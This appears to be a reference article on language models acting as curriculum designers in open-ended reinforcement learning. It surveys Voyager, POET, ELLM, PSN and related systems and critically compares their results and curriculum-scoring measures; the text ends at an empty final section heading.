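# Language models as curriculum designers in open-ended learning

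## What a language-model curriculum loop is

In machine learning, a curriculum is the order in which a learning system practices tasks and how often it practices each one. People can write a curriculum by hand, draw tasks at random, or let an algorithm choose them. Since 2023, several research groups have used a large language model, a neural network trained on vast amounts of text, to choose tasks. The model receives a summary of what the learning system can already do and names the next task. In some set-ups, it also writes the code for the practice environment. The language model is called the proposer, and the system practicing the tasks is called the learner.

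### Wood, a table, a pickaxe

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. Crafter, a small survival game that Hafner introduced in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (2021), is simple enough to illustrate every term.

The environment is the game, which consists of a map of grass, trees, water and rock, and the rules that determine what each move does. The agent is the program that plays, and in a curriculum loop it is usually the learner. At each step it receives an observation, here a small picture of the nearby cells and its inventory, and picks one of 17 actions. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, typically a neural network whose numerical weights change during training. To make a pickaxe, the agent must collect wood from a tree,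 use some of it to place a table, and then choose the "make wood pickaxe" action while standing near the table with enough wood left. The action does nothing if the agent lacks the materials.

An episode is one play-through on a freshly generated map. It ends when the player's health reaches zero or after 10,000 steps. The reward is the score: +1 the first time in an episode that the agent unlocks each of 22 achievements, with small corrections for health lost and regained. The success rate on a task is the share of episodes in which the agent managed it at least once. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, give the standard aim of training, which is to find the policy π with the highest expected discounted return:

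J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here rₖ is the reward at step k, and γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Hafner also ran a player that chose its actions at random. It collected wood in 24.4% of episodes, placed a table in 4.4%, made a wood pickaxe in 0.3%, and collected stone, the next material up, in 0.0%. Placing a table was about five times rarer than collecting wood, and making a pickaxe was about fifteen times rarer than placing a table. Human experts did all three in each of 100 recorded games.

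### Why the order of tasks matters

Suppose an agent in Crafter is rewarded only for collecting a diamond. This requires an iron pickaxe, and making one requires a table, a furnace, wood, coal and iron. Researchers call such a reward sparse. An untrained policy acts roughly at random, so every episode scores zero and the training algorithm gets no signal for improving the policy.

In Group Relative Policy Optimization, which Li and colleagues describe as an efficient recent alternative to older training methods, the learner attempts the same task several times. Attempt i earns reward rᵢ, and the algorithm gives it an "advantage".

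Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / (σ + δ)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards and δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training then makes the actions in high-advantage attempts more likely. If every attempt fails, each rᵢ equals μ and every advantage is zero. The same happens if every attempt succeeds. A learner of this kind gets its signal from tasks that it manages some of the time, and a curriculum is a way of keeping it supplied with them.

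A curriculum can determine whether an agent learns a hard task at all. In an early Minecraft experiment from *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning* (2017), agents had to reach a target across four rooms separated by lava and walls. Agents that trained only on this task made no progress. Those that first practised on four easier layouts, starting with a single room, learned it to an acceptable level within two million steps. Each learning curve is based on only three runs, but the difference between the two groups is large.

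### The loop in six steps

Systems differ in detail, but most of them can be laid out as the same cycle.

1. Propose. The language model receives a description of the environment and a record of the learner's results, and it names a task, such as "place a table". A task comprises a goal, the world in which the learner pursues it, and a rule for telling whether the learner reached it.
2. Filter. The system drops tasks that are still out of reach, tasks that the learner has mastered, and tasks that hardly anyone would think worth learning, such as collecting seven pieces of wood after having collected six.
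3. Build. The system sets up somewhere to practise. In a fixed game this may mean no more than starting an episode. Elsewhere the model writes the terrain, the objects and the reward as code. One generated practice world, with its starting state, rules and goal, is a level.
4. Train. The learner practises.
5. Check. A piece of code or another model decides whether the learner completed the task. This success check is separate from the training reward, which may pay for partial progress such as walking towards a tree.
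6. Archive. The system stores the task and its outcome in a task archive, and the proposer develops new tasks from that record.

The loop is closed when the learner's measured results go back to the proposer. A model that writes the whole list of tasks in advance cannot adapt to a learner that stalls on the third one. The order of the steps can vary. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) has the model write the environment first and judge afterwards whether the task is new enough to train on, and it archives failures along with successes. Mistakes can also affect later tasks. If a faulty success check adds to the archive a skill the learner does not have, the next proposals build on that skill.

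Systems differ greatly in how the training step works. In some, the learner is a language model whose weights stay frozen. It writes a program to do the task, runs it, revises it, and keeps the working version as a skill. Voyager, a Minecraft agent from 2023, is the best-known example. In others, practice changes the weights of a policy that chooses individual actions. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), whose system *OMNI* is of this second kind, note that learning actions directly may take more computation but avoids the limits of relying on a ready-made library of game commands.

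When someone reports that a learner "acquired" a number of skills, it matters whether the learner is a frozen language model or a policy that started from random weights. A frozen model already has knowledge of the game from text, so an early success may owe little to the curriculum. Progress is easier to credit to practice in a randomly initialized policy, which starts with no knowledge of the game.

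### What "open-ended" means

Many builders of these loops want them to be open-ended, meaning that they keep producing new and learnable tasks or skills with no fixed end point. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) define a system as open-ended if its outputs are both novel and learnable to an observer who watches them and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting output T after seeing the outputs up to time t. The system is novel if, for every t and every T after it, some output T′ later than T has a larger expected error, E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. It is learnable if seeing more of the history always lowers the expected error, so that E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)] whenever t < t′ < T.

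A television can illustrate the difference between novelty and learnability. If it shows random static, an observer soon learns the statistics of the static, which is then no longer novel. If someone keeps switching it to arbitrary, unrelated channels, the channels are novel but not learnable, because past channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

Real systems satisfy the definition only temporarily, if at all. Hughes and colleagues cite AdA, an agent that trained in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion task variants. Its novelty began to level off after about a month of training, which they attribute to the limited richness of the tasks and the size of the agent's network.

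### From novelty search to language models

The idea of letting an algorithm invent its own problems is older than language models. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) traces its approach to novelty search, an algorithm that ignores the goal and selects candidates by how much their behaviour differs from an archive of earlier behaviour. Novelty search did well in mazes where heading straight for the exit leads into a dead end. The reasoning was that the intermediate steps to a hard solution often look nothing like the solution, so an algorithm should collect unusual behaviours and build on them.

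Novelty search left the maze itself unchanged. POET generated the problems too. It began with a flat obstacle course and an untrained network controlling a two-legged walker, and then repeated three operations:

- It copied courses on which the paired walker already scored at least 200 and randomly altered features such as the height of the stumps, the width of the gaps or the roughness of the ground. It admitted a new course only if an existing walker scored between 50 and 300 on it, and gave priority to the most novel.
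- It trained each walker on its own course.
- It tried walkers out on one another's courses and replaced the resident wherever a newcomer did better.

Most of the six-step loop is already here, with random mutation in the proposer's place.

Wang and colleagues then trained new walkers directly on courses that POET had invented and solved. On three of these courses, the best scores from five runs were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, against a success mark of 230. The walkers had learned to stop in front of the first serious obstacle, because falling carried a 100-point penalty. A hand-made curriculum that raised the obstacles gradually, using the same amount of computation, often solved the mildest class of courses but fell short on the two harder classes. Without the exchange of walkers between courses, POET solved none of the hardest class. In one run, a walker on flat ground had settled into shuffling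 along on its knees. Its descendant on a course with stumps had to stand up, and when POET moved that walker back to the flat course, it eventually scored 349, compared with 309 for the shuffling gait.

These comparisons favour POET in one respect, because it had already solved the test courses. They are good evidence that a single planned path can miss skills that a branching search finds. They do not show that POET could reach a course chosen in advance, and Wang and colleagues say it offers no such guarantee.

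The original POET also described every course with a handful of numbers, and after about 20,000 iterations it ran out of courses that were both new and solvable. This was measured by ANNECS, a metric that Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020) introduced with *Enhanced POET*. The new version generated terrain with small evolving neural networks, which can in principle produce any ground profile. It also changed how novelty was measured. The original compared courses by their hand-picked numbers, so anyone applying it to another domain would have had to design a new measure. Enhanced POET ranks all its walkers, past and present, by their performance on a course, and counts the course as novel if the ranking is unlike those on other courses. On the old terrain, this measure needed about 82% more computation to reach the same variety. With the richer terrain, the system was still inventing and solving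 new courses at 60,000 iterations, though Wang, Lehman and colleagues expected that the domain of obstacle courses would eventually be exhausted.

*AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) placed this work in a larger programme. Clune, a senior author on both POET papers, proposed AI-generating algorithms, which would learn how to produce general artificial intelligence so that people would not have to build it part by part. The proposal's three pillars are automated searches for network architectures, learning rules, and effective training environments. Clune thought the third was the least studied and probably the hardest.

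It also introduced the term "Darwin Complete" for an encoding that can generate any possible learning environment. POET's encoding fell far short of this, since it couldn't express a door, a lake to swim in or a game of chess. Program code comes much closer. Faldor and colleagues note that a general-purpose language such as Python could in principle describe any environment a computer can simulate, although their own system wrote code for only one physics simulator.

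Choosing tasks from such a space is harder because nearly all of them are useless as practice. Researchers had tried for years to write a formula for what is worth exploring, and Zhang and colleagues review how those formulas failed. They cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people optimise for it. An agent rewarded for novelty can produce endless trivial variants. An agent given tasks according to how fast it is improving could spend forever arranging silverware in slightly different patterns, since each pattern is learnable. Enhanced POET's ranking has a similar gap, because it detects that a course is different but not whether the difference is worthwhile.

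Language models offered another approach. People often write about what they find interesting or dull, and Zhang and colleagues argued that a model trained on that writing has learned a sense of what is interesting that nobody had managed to put into a formula. Hughes and colleagues add that the same models can produce variations on an existing example, so one model can both suggest candidates and choose among them. In 2023 this approach was reasonable but unproven. The things readers find interesting in a text may differ from what a half-trained policy should practise next, and only experiments with learners could show how far the two agree.

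### Three crafting games

Much of the evidence comes from three related games. Each has a technology tree, in which simple items are prerequisites for better ones.

Crafter, the smallest of these environments, is a two-dimensional world of 64 by 64 cells with the 22 achievements described above. It is hard for both people and learning algorithms. In 100 games, Hafner's human experts found a diamond in 12 and unlocked all 22 achievements in 5. PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, made a wood pickaxe in 21.1% of its training episodes and a stone pickaxe in 0.0% over the standard one million steps.

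In *Craftax*, Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) rewrote Crafter to run up to 250 times faster. Given a billion steps, plain PPO collected about 90% of the maximum reward in 51 minutes on one graphics processor. Crediting a curriculum with success in Crafter therefore requires checking how many steps the learner without a curriculum received. Their main game, Craftax, is much harder, with nine floors, 65 achievements, and potions whose effects change between episodes. One of its designers needed roughly five hours of play to complete every achievement in a single run. After a billion steps, the 2024 baselines had learned most of the basic achievements but none of the advanced ones. Only one of the methods that chose practice levels automatically, without a language model, clearly beat random levels.

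Minecraft, the game that inspired Crafter, is a three-dimensional world of one-metre blocks with forests, deserts, caves and oceans. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) counts over 350 crafting recipes and lists the 12 milestones that researchers commonly reward, which start with a log, continue through wooden, stone and iron pickaxes, and end with a diamond. Diamonds are two to ten times rarer than other ores, and *The MineRL 2019 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (2019) says it is practically impossible to obtain one by naive random exploration.

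## Asking a language model for the next task: Voyager in Minecraft

Shortly before Voyager, two research groups had a language model set goals for a learner. Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, trained policies from random weights in a modified version of Crafter. At every step, their system, ELLM, gave a language model a text description of the player's situation and a list of verbs, and the model suggested goals. The learner earned a reward when a description of what it had just done was close enough in meaning to a suggestion, at most once per goal in an episode. About 65% of the suggestions were sensible and achievable at that moment. With no reward from the game itself, the learner learned to unlock about six achievements per episode. Methods that reward novelty alone stayed below three, while a learner rewarded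 for exactly the right goals reached nine. However, the language model never suggested making a wood pickaxe, so the learner got no reward for making one. The prompt described the current situation but left out the learner's record, so the model had no information that could reveal the gap.

*Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* (Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues, 2023) used the language model for more of the learning loop. Its agent, LMA3, practised in a text-based kitchen. ChatGPT combined goals the agent had already reached into new ones, described what the agent had achieved in each episode, and judged which goals it had met. In 10,000 episodes the agent built up about 9,000 distinct goal descriptions. That count overstates the variety, since two descriptions can be synonyms. The more complex goals that ChatGPT proposed all involved preparing some kind of recipe. Adding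 these proposals increased the variety of goals only slightly, and changing eleven examples in the prompt for describing past episodes increased it more. On 100 episodes that people had labelled, ChatGPT missed 9% of the real successes and counted 9% of the real failures as successes. LMA3 is better evidence about inventing goals than about learning skills, because the kitchen was identical in every episode and the agent just stored the shortest sequence of actions that had reached each goal.

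### One cycle, from proposal to stored skill

In *VOYAGER*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) built a Minecraft agent around GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. GPT-4 proposes tasks, writes programs to carry them out, and judges the results, with separate calls and prompts for each role. During a run, the agent builds up a library of working programs, a list of completed tasks, and a list of failed tasks.

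The proposer's prompt opens with the aim, which is to discover as many diverse things as possible. It then describes in text the agent's inventory and equipment, the kinds of block within 32 blocks, nearby creatures, the type of landscape, the time of day, and the agent's health, hunger and position. The two lists of tasks follow. GPT-3.5, a cheaper model, adds background by generating and answering five to ten questions, such as what a player can find in a sparse jungle, optionally with the help of a Minecraft wiki. At first, though, the prompt contains only the equipment, the position, the nearby blocks and a short list of core items. Creatures appear after five completed tasks, the full inventory after seven, and the questions and answers after fifteen.

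The prompt also requires each task to be a single phrase, such as "Mine [quantity] [block]". The task should be new and interesting but not too hard. The prompt excludes building, placing, planting and trading because the text description of the agent's state would not show whether the agent had completed them.

If the proposed task is "Craft a wooden pickaxe", GPT-4 writes a JavaScript function to do it. Its prompt includes general advice from GPT-3.5, the five most relevant programs from the library, and a set of ready-made commands built on Mineflayer, a programming interface for controlling a Minecraft character. One command makes the character walk to nearby blocks of a given kind and collect them. Others make it craft an item, smelt ore, or fight a creature and pick up what the creature drops.

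The function then runs in the game, and its failures come back as text. This might be a message from a command that a stone shovel needs two more sticks, or an error from the code interpreter that there is no such item as an "acacia axe". After the second, GPT-4 rewrites the function to make a wooden axe.

Another GPT-4 call checks whether the agent completed the task, a step Wang and colleagues call self-verification. It receives the task and the agent's state after the program has run. One worked example in its prompt is a failed attempt at the pickaxe. The inventory holds a crafting table, six planks and four sticks but no pickaxe, so the correct verdict is failure, with the advice to use three planks and two sticks at the table. When a check fails, the programmer role receives the advice and tries again. After four unsuccessful rounds, the task goes on the failed list and the proposer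 chooses another, though it may return to the old one later.

If the verdict is success, the system adds the function to the library. GPT-3.5 writes a short description of it, and another model turns the description into an embedding, a vector of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. For a new task, the system looks up the five closest matches. In a test of 309 retrievals, the top five included the right skill 96.5% of the time. Stored functions can call one another. For example, the function for smelting five pieces of raw iron calls a furnace-making function if the agent has no furnace.

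The proposer receives feedback on earlier tasks, but that feedback is coarse. A skill that worked once counts as complete, and the proposer gets neither a success rate nor a measure of learning progress (the recent change in that rate). The check also uses only the end state, not what changed during the task. Another worked example in its prompt accepts "Kill 1 zombie" as done because there is rotten flesh in the inventory, but flesh left over from an earlier fight would also pass.

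### Three runs of 160 iterations

Wang and colleagues ran Voyager three times, each for 160 prompting iterations, or rounds of writing and running code. Voyager collected 63, 58 and 67 different items in the three runs, an average of 63.

The Voyager paper compares Voyager with adapted versions of three general agent designs, ReAct, Reflexion and AutoGPT, which other developers had made for text tasks. Each received one standing instruction, to explore the world and get as many items as possible. ReAct and Reflexion never collected more than five items in a run. AutoGPT, which breaks a goal into subgoals, collected 11, 22 and 25 items in three runs. The claim that Voyager finds 3.3 times as many items is relative to AutoGPT.

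The best-known figure in the abstract is that Voyager reaches milestones "up to 15.3× faster". This figure comes from the easiest step, making a first wooden tool, which took Voyager 6 iterations on average and AutoGPT 92. The ratio falls to 8.5 for stone tools (11 iterations against 94) and to 6.4 for iron tools (21 against 135).

AutoGPT's results also varied widely between runs. Wang and colleagues report that it made wooden, stone and iron tools in all three runs, but their list of what each run collected shows no tools for the run with 11 items. They give its iron result as 135 ± 103 iterations. Three numbers that average 135 and never exceed the stated limit of 160 can't vary that much, so at least one run probably continued past the limit. One slow run out of three therefore accounts for a good part of the 15.3 ratio, so although Voyager was clearly faster, the size of the ratio means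 little.

Voyager made a diamond tool in one of its three runs, after 102 iterations. None of the other designs made one. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues placed the agent in a fresh world with an empty inventory and assigned it four goals, one of which was a diamond pickaxe. GPT-4 broke each goal into steps, so the proposer had no part in this test. Voyager made the diamond pickaxe in all three attempts with its library, in 19 iterations on average, and in two attempts without it. In the open-ended runs, the proposer was instructed to seek variety, and the runs produced it. The two that ended without a diamond tool may therefore have failed because they ran out of time or the proposer chose other tasks, more than because the agent lacked the ability.

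In the same test, where someone else set the four goals, Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts with its library. Without the library, it succeeded in 11 but usually took longer. AutoGPT failed all 12 attempts on its own and succeeded in 4 of 12 when it could use Voyager's library.

### What the ablations show about the curriculum

In an ablation, researchers remove or replace one part of a system and measure how much worse it performs. When Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-4's proposals with a random curriculum, the number of items the agent discovered fell by 93%, which would leave about four.

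The random curriculum drew each task from 101 items that Voyager had obtained, which makes it a very weak baseline. An agent with no items might draw a diamond sword, spend four rounds failing to make it, and then draw an iron chestplate. If every task fails after four rounds, 160 iterations cover only 40 tasks. The experiment confirms that order matters in a game with a technology tree, as the random player in Crafter had already shown. It doesn't show that finding a good order requires a language model.

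Wang and colleagues also tested a hand-written curriculum of ten tasks, from "Mine 3 wood log" to "Mine 1 diamond". It led to fewer different items collected than GPT-4's curriculum did. A short list of steps toward a diamond is bound to do badly on that measure, even if it works well for getting a diamond.

Two other comparisons would have been more informative. One would choose at random from the items that the agent could make or reach with what it already had, which a short program could work out from the game's recipes. Any advantage that GPT-4's curriculum still had would then come from its judgement about what to do next. The other would have GPT-4 write a long list of tasks in advance, without seeing the agent's results, to measure the value of using those results to choose tasks. The published ablations include neither comparison, so it is unclear how much of the curriculum's value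 comes from adapting to the agent and how much from knowing the usual order of play.

Removing self-verification cut the number of items by 73%, the largest loss from removing any of the three kinds of feedback. Self-verification supplies advice for the next attempt and determines when the system stops. Without it, the agent spent exactly four rounds on every task, including those it had completed in the first, so part of the 73% must come from wasting a fixed budget. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of agents for the physical world, concludes from this result that the test for accepting a skill into a library affects what an agent learns to reuse. The survey also describes ASPIRE, a robot system with a stricter test. A repair enters its shared library only after a fresh verifier agent has reproduced the repair's success.

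The skill library mattered mainly late in a run. Without it, Voyager made wooden and stone tools about as quickly as with it, but took 29 iterations instead of 21 to make an iron tool, and then its progress levelled off. It made no diamond tool in three runs, but the full version made one in only a single run, so the difference depends on that run.

In the ablation that may be most useful for judging the curriculum, Wang and colleagues kept GPT-4 as proposer and critic and used GPT-3.5 only to write the code. The full version collected 5.7 times as many items, which implies that the weaker one collected about 11. A good proposer therefore achieves little if the learner cannot write the code.

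The comparisons with other agent designs cannot isolate the curriculum's effect either, because all three designs lacked both an automatic curriculum and a skill library. ReAct and AutoGPT also had no success check, and AutoGPT treated a subgoal as complete if its code ran without an error. All three were given a vague instruction, while Voyager had a long prompt that its designers had written for Minecraft.

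Two features of the set-up made the tasks easier to carry out. The ready-made commands handle seeing, walking and aiming, which a policy that works from screen images has to learn. Wang and colleagues therefore did not compare Voyager with such policies. The agent also kept its inventory when it died, so it lost little by falling into lava.

GPT-4's prior knowledge of Minecraft is harder to separate out. The usual progression from wood to stone to iron, for instance, is standard advice for players. *Lomekwi* (2026), a paper on how language-model agents discover tools, uses Voyager to illustrate the problem. To obtain rotten flesh, an agent must come across a zombie and realise that zombies drop it. A newcomer has to learn what zombies drop, but this is already part of GPT-4's prior knowledge. *ADAM* (2024), which introduced another Minecraft agent, also describes Voyager and similar agents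 as more or less dependent on such knowledge, and tested its own agent with altered crafting recipes.

Voyager showed some signs of adapting to its surroundings. It collected cactus, sandstone and bamboo in the run that passed through a desert and a bamboo jungle, and a snowball in the run that crossed snowy plains. The proposer was given the nearby blocks and may well have set tasks to collect these items, but an agent that picked up whatever lay in its path would have collected similar ones.

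### What the proposer gets wrong

Knowledge from text also causes the proposer's mistakes. Voyager's proposer sometimes proposed making a copper sword or a copper chestplate. Neither item existed in the game, though Minecraft has copper and has swords and chestplates of other metals. The programmer role made similar mistakes, such as trying to burn cobblestone as fuel and calling commands that were not in the interface.

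An impossible task of this kind wastes at most four iterations before it goes on the failed list, which is available to the proposer. An omission, such as the wood pickaxe in ELLM, is more serious because a task that is never attempted leaves no record of failure. Someone building such a loop will notice the copper swords in the log, but can find the missing pickaxe only by comparing the log with a list of possible tasks.

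The success check can make a good proposal look like a failure. Wang and colleagues report that the check sometimes did not count spider string in the inventory as evidence that the agent had beaten a spider. The proposer then gets the wrong information about what the agent can do.

The wording of a task can also cause problems between the roles. Smyth and Suglia (2025) found in *VoyagerVision* that the proposer and the rest of the system could misinterpret quantities. If the agent has 4 logs and needs 11, a task to gather the missing 7 is ambiguous when the checker uses only the final inventory. They changed the prompt so that the proposer always gives the total, which is 11 in this case.

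### Text, screenshots and video

The version of GPT-4 available to Voyager's designers accepted only text, so the original Voyager had no images and its designers banned building tasks. When people took over as critics and looked at the screen, the agent built a house and a Nether portal, the gateway to another part of the game. The tasks a proposer can usefully suggest thus depend on what the critic can verify.

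Smyth and Suglia removed this restriction by giving all three roles screenshots from the agent's viewpoint. To measure the effect of the model change alone, they first replaced GPT-4 with GPT-4o, which accepts images, and changed the prompts as little as possible. This made Voyager slower. It needed 11 iterations for a wooden pickaxe and 19 for a stone one, and it made an iron pickaxe within 30 iterations in two of three runs. Smyth and Suglia suspect that the prompts suited GPT-4 better. Adding screenshots hardly changed these numbers, as one would expect, since a text inventory already contains everything needed to decide whether the agent has a pickaxe.

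The agent needed both images and new instructions to build. Smyth and Suglia changed the proposer's aim from discovering diverse things to building diverse things and deleted the rule against construction. In 12 runs of 50 iterations, the agent then completed an average of 2.75 different structures, most of them simple. They also chose five structures for the agent to build, from a pole three blocks high to a portal, and checked the results themselves. The agent succeeded in 12 of 25 attempts on flat ground and in 6 of 25 on natural terrain. Its own check recorded 20 successes instead of 18, and both errors involved a pyramid.

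The images in these experiments show the world, while *Open-Ended Multi-Agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-Modal LLMs* (Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco, 2026) shows the proposer how the learner behaves. The learner is a reinforcement learning policy that controls a team of soldiers in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles based on a strategy game. After the policy has trained on one battle for ten million steps, the proposer, a small video-language model, receives a match recording of up to ten seconds, the win rate and the list of earlier tasks. It then picks the next battle and a difficulty level.

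A win rate can conceal progress. In one recorded match, the learner's team gained a clear advantage in numbers but then lost to a single remaining enemy. The win rate was 0%, but the proposer kept the team on the same battle, and the rate rose to about 80%. Pantè and colleagues take this choice as a sign that the proposer recognised a strategy close to success. It may have, but they had also instructed it not to repeat a combination of battle and difficulty, so the choice could have been a lucky failure to follow instructions.

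The controlled comparison is stronger evidence. Pantè and colleagues built one version of the system without the video and another that chose battles at random. After each learner completed a curriculum of 16 tasks, they trained it for another ten million steps on three battles that no curriculum had included. Each result comes from five runs.

| Held-out battle | With video | Text only | Random order |
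|---|---|---|---|
| 10 marines against 11 | 53% | 51% | 49% |
| 3 stalkers against 4 zealots | 84% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 stalkers and 5 zealots on each side | 76% | 21% | 59% |

The numbers are final win rates. Video made a large difference in two of the three battles. The text-only proposer did no better than chance overall and worse on the last battle, though its results there varied widely between runs. A language model given the win rate, the history and the names of the battles was not a useful curriculum designer in this game. This was a small model (7 billion parameters), and a stronger one might do better with text alone. Two methods that chose battles using a numerical score of how much the learner could still gain ended with win rates below 5% on all three battles.

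In a further comparison, ordinary training beat the video-guided curriculum on two of the three battles when it used settings that other researchers had tuned separately for each battle. Finding those settings took roughly 100 times as many steps per battle as the whole curriculum.

This proposer also suggested tasks that did not exist, about once per curriculum. Pantè and colleagues print three sample answers, and two of them name battles that were not on its list. A simple program corrected such cases by replacing each answer with the closest match on the list of valid battles. This works only where someone can list all the tasks in advance. In Minecraft, such a program would change a copper sword to an iron one, but it would also restrict the proposer to a fixed list of tasks.

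### Reruns and successors in Minecraft

Later researchers have rerun Voyager with newer models and built agents to surpass it. Shi, Yuan and Liu (2026) made the most careful comparison in *Evolving Programmatic Skill Networks*. They ran Voyager's published code six times each with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, and Qwen3-Coder-Next, an openly available model for programming. They also tested ADAM and their own agent, the Programmatic Skill Network (PSN).

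The table gives the average number of iterations to the first tool of each kind, counting only the runs that made one. The share of runs that succeeded is in brackets. Smyth and Suglia's figures are for pickaxes and stop at 30 iterations.

| Agent and tester | Language model | Wood | Stone | Iron | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager, Wang and colleagues | GPT-4 | 6 (3/3) | 11 (3/3) | 21 (3/3) | 102 (1/3) |
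| Voyager, Smyth and Suglia | GPT-4o | 11 (3/3) | 19 (3/3) | 25 (2/3) | not tested |
| Voyager, Shi and colleagues | GPT-5-mini | 6 (6/6) | 13 (6/6) | 34 (6/6) | 99 (2/6) |
| Voyager, Shi and colleagues | Qwen3-Coder-Next | 9 (6/6) | 24 (6/6) | 60 (4/6) | 94 (1/6) |
| ADAM, Shi and colleagues | GPT-5-mini | 21 (3/3) | 36 (3/3) | 52 (3/3) | 74 (3/3) |
| PSN, Shi and colleagues | GPT-5-mini | 5 (6/6) | 10 (6/6) | 22 (6/6) | 35 (6/6) |
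| PSN, Shi and colleagues | Qwen3-Coder-Next | 7 (6/6) | 18 (6/6) | 38 (6/6) | 49 (6/6) |

Voyager's original result held up well when another group ran it with other models. It still made wooden and stone tools in every run and a diamond tool in a minority of runs. The newer models did not make it faster, but they are small, and the table has no results for the strongest models of 2026.

PSN made a diamond tool in all six runs with either model. It improves on Voyager in how it handles a skill after the agent has written it. Voyager adds the function to its library and does not revise it. PSN also records which functions call which others. When a task fails, it uses the record of the run to trace the fault to a particular function, which a language model then repairs.

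Constant repairs could damage skills that already work, so PSN edits reliable ones less often. Each skill has a value V, which is its estimated success rate minus a term for uncertainty that shrinks as the skill runs more often. The probability of an update is

P = 0.9 · σ(5(0.6 − V)) + 0.1

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A skill with V = 0 gets an update about 96% of the time, and one with V = 1 about 21% of the time. PSN also merges duplicate skills, and it undoes a merger if the success rate on three recent tasks drops by more than 20%. For a new goal, it first works backwards through the skills it has, looking for one that produces what the goal requires, then for one that produces what that skill requires, and asks the language model for a plan only when this search fails.

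Without the repair mechanism, PSN made no diamond tool in three runs. This suggests that Voyager struggled with diamonds at least partly because its skills were unreliable, and that choosing better tasks would not have been enough to solve the problem. Shi and colleagues did not change how tasks are chosen.

*When the World Is the Test Suite* describes another successor, Odyssey, whose designers supplied a library of 40 basic and 183 composite skills, some of them from Voyager. Without that library, a model with 8 billion parameters largely failed to write working code for open-ended exploration. Supplying the skills is a sensible way to get a small model to play Minecraft, but an agent that starts with 223 skills has less to discover, and a count of its achievements can't be compared directly with Voyager's.

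Shi and colleagues added obsidian as a milestone beyond diamond tools, since players can mine it only with a diamond pickaxe. Voyager and ADAM never obtained it. PSN obtained it in one of six runs with GPT-5-mini, after 77 iterations, and never with Qwen3-Coder-Next.

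## Estimating which tasks the learner can learn now

Voyager records each task as completed or failed. These labels seldom suit a policy trained by reinforcement learning, which may complete a task in 3% of episodes at one point in training and 40% later. Choosing the next task requires an estimate of how much the learner would gain from practising each one now. Researchers can't observe that gain in advance, so they use proxies, most of which they calculate from the success rate p.

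### Bands, regret, learnability and learning progress

The simplest rule is a success band, where the curriculum trains only on tasks whose success rate lies between two fixed limits, often 0.1 and 0.9. POET used this kind of rule to admit new courses, with score limits of 50 and 300.

Regret is the gap between the best achievable return on a task and the learner's actual return:

regret = U(π*) − U(π)

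Here U is the expected discounted return, π is the learner's current policy and π* is the best possible policy for that task. Calculating this exactly requires knowing the best policy, which is possible only in very simple tasks (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024, *No Regrets*). Practical systems use an estimate, such as the highest return the learner has obtained on the task minus its usual return.

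The learnability score is p(1 − p), where p is the learner's success rate. Rutherford and colleagues explain p as the chance that an attempt gives the learner a success to learn from, and 1 − p as the room left for improvement. The score peaks at 0.25 when p is one half and falls to zero when the learner always fails or always succeeds.

Learning progress is the recent change in the success rate. Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain*, measure it with two moving averages:

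p_fast ← (1 − a) · p_fast + a · p_measured

p_slow ← (1 − a) · p_slow + a · p_fast

learning progress = |p_fast − p_slow|

The constant a, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the averages respond. While the learner improves, the slow average lags behind the fast one. When the success rate settles, the two converge and the score returns to zero. Because of the absolute value, a task the learner is forgetting also scores highly.

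### Four tasks compared

Suppose a curriculum has to choose among four tasks, each with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The learner has mastered the first task and is improving on the second. The outcome of the third is a coin flip, which practice can't change. The learner has never solved the fourth.

| Task | p_slow | p_fast | Band 0.1–0.9 | Best return seen minus average | p(1 − p) | Learning progress |
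|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 0.98 | 0.98 | out | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Improving | 0.10 | 0.20 | in | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Coin flip | 0.50 | 0.50 | in | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Never solved | 0 | 0 | out | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three of the four measures rate the coin flip as a good task to train on, although the learner can't improve at it. It falls inside the band, it gets the highest learnability score, and its estimated regret is large because the learner's best result was lucky. Exact regret would be zero, since no policy can win more than half the time. Kanitscheider and colleagues give a realistic case from Minecraft, where jungle planks are available only to a player who starts in a jungle. If that happens in 20% of episodes, a learner with perfect technique stays at p = 0.2, and the task's learnability score is 0.16, the same as that of the improving task in the table.

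Only learning progress ranks the improving task first and gives the coin flip a score of zero. However, it cannot distinguish an impossible task from one the learner is about to solve (fourth row), because both score zero. The band, the learnability score and the regret estimate cannot distinguish them either. Exact regret would, but it gives its highest score to any solvable task the learner always fails, including tasks far too hard for it to learn now. If the designer assumes that every task can be solved, the regret becomes 1 − p, and impossible tasks get the highest score.

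### When a success rate of one half is a good target

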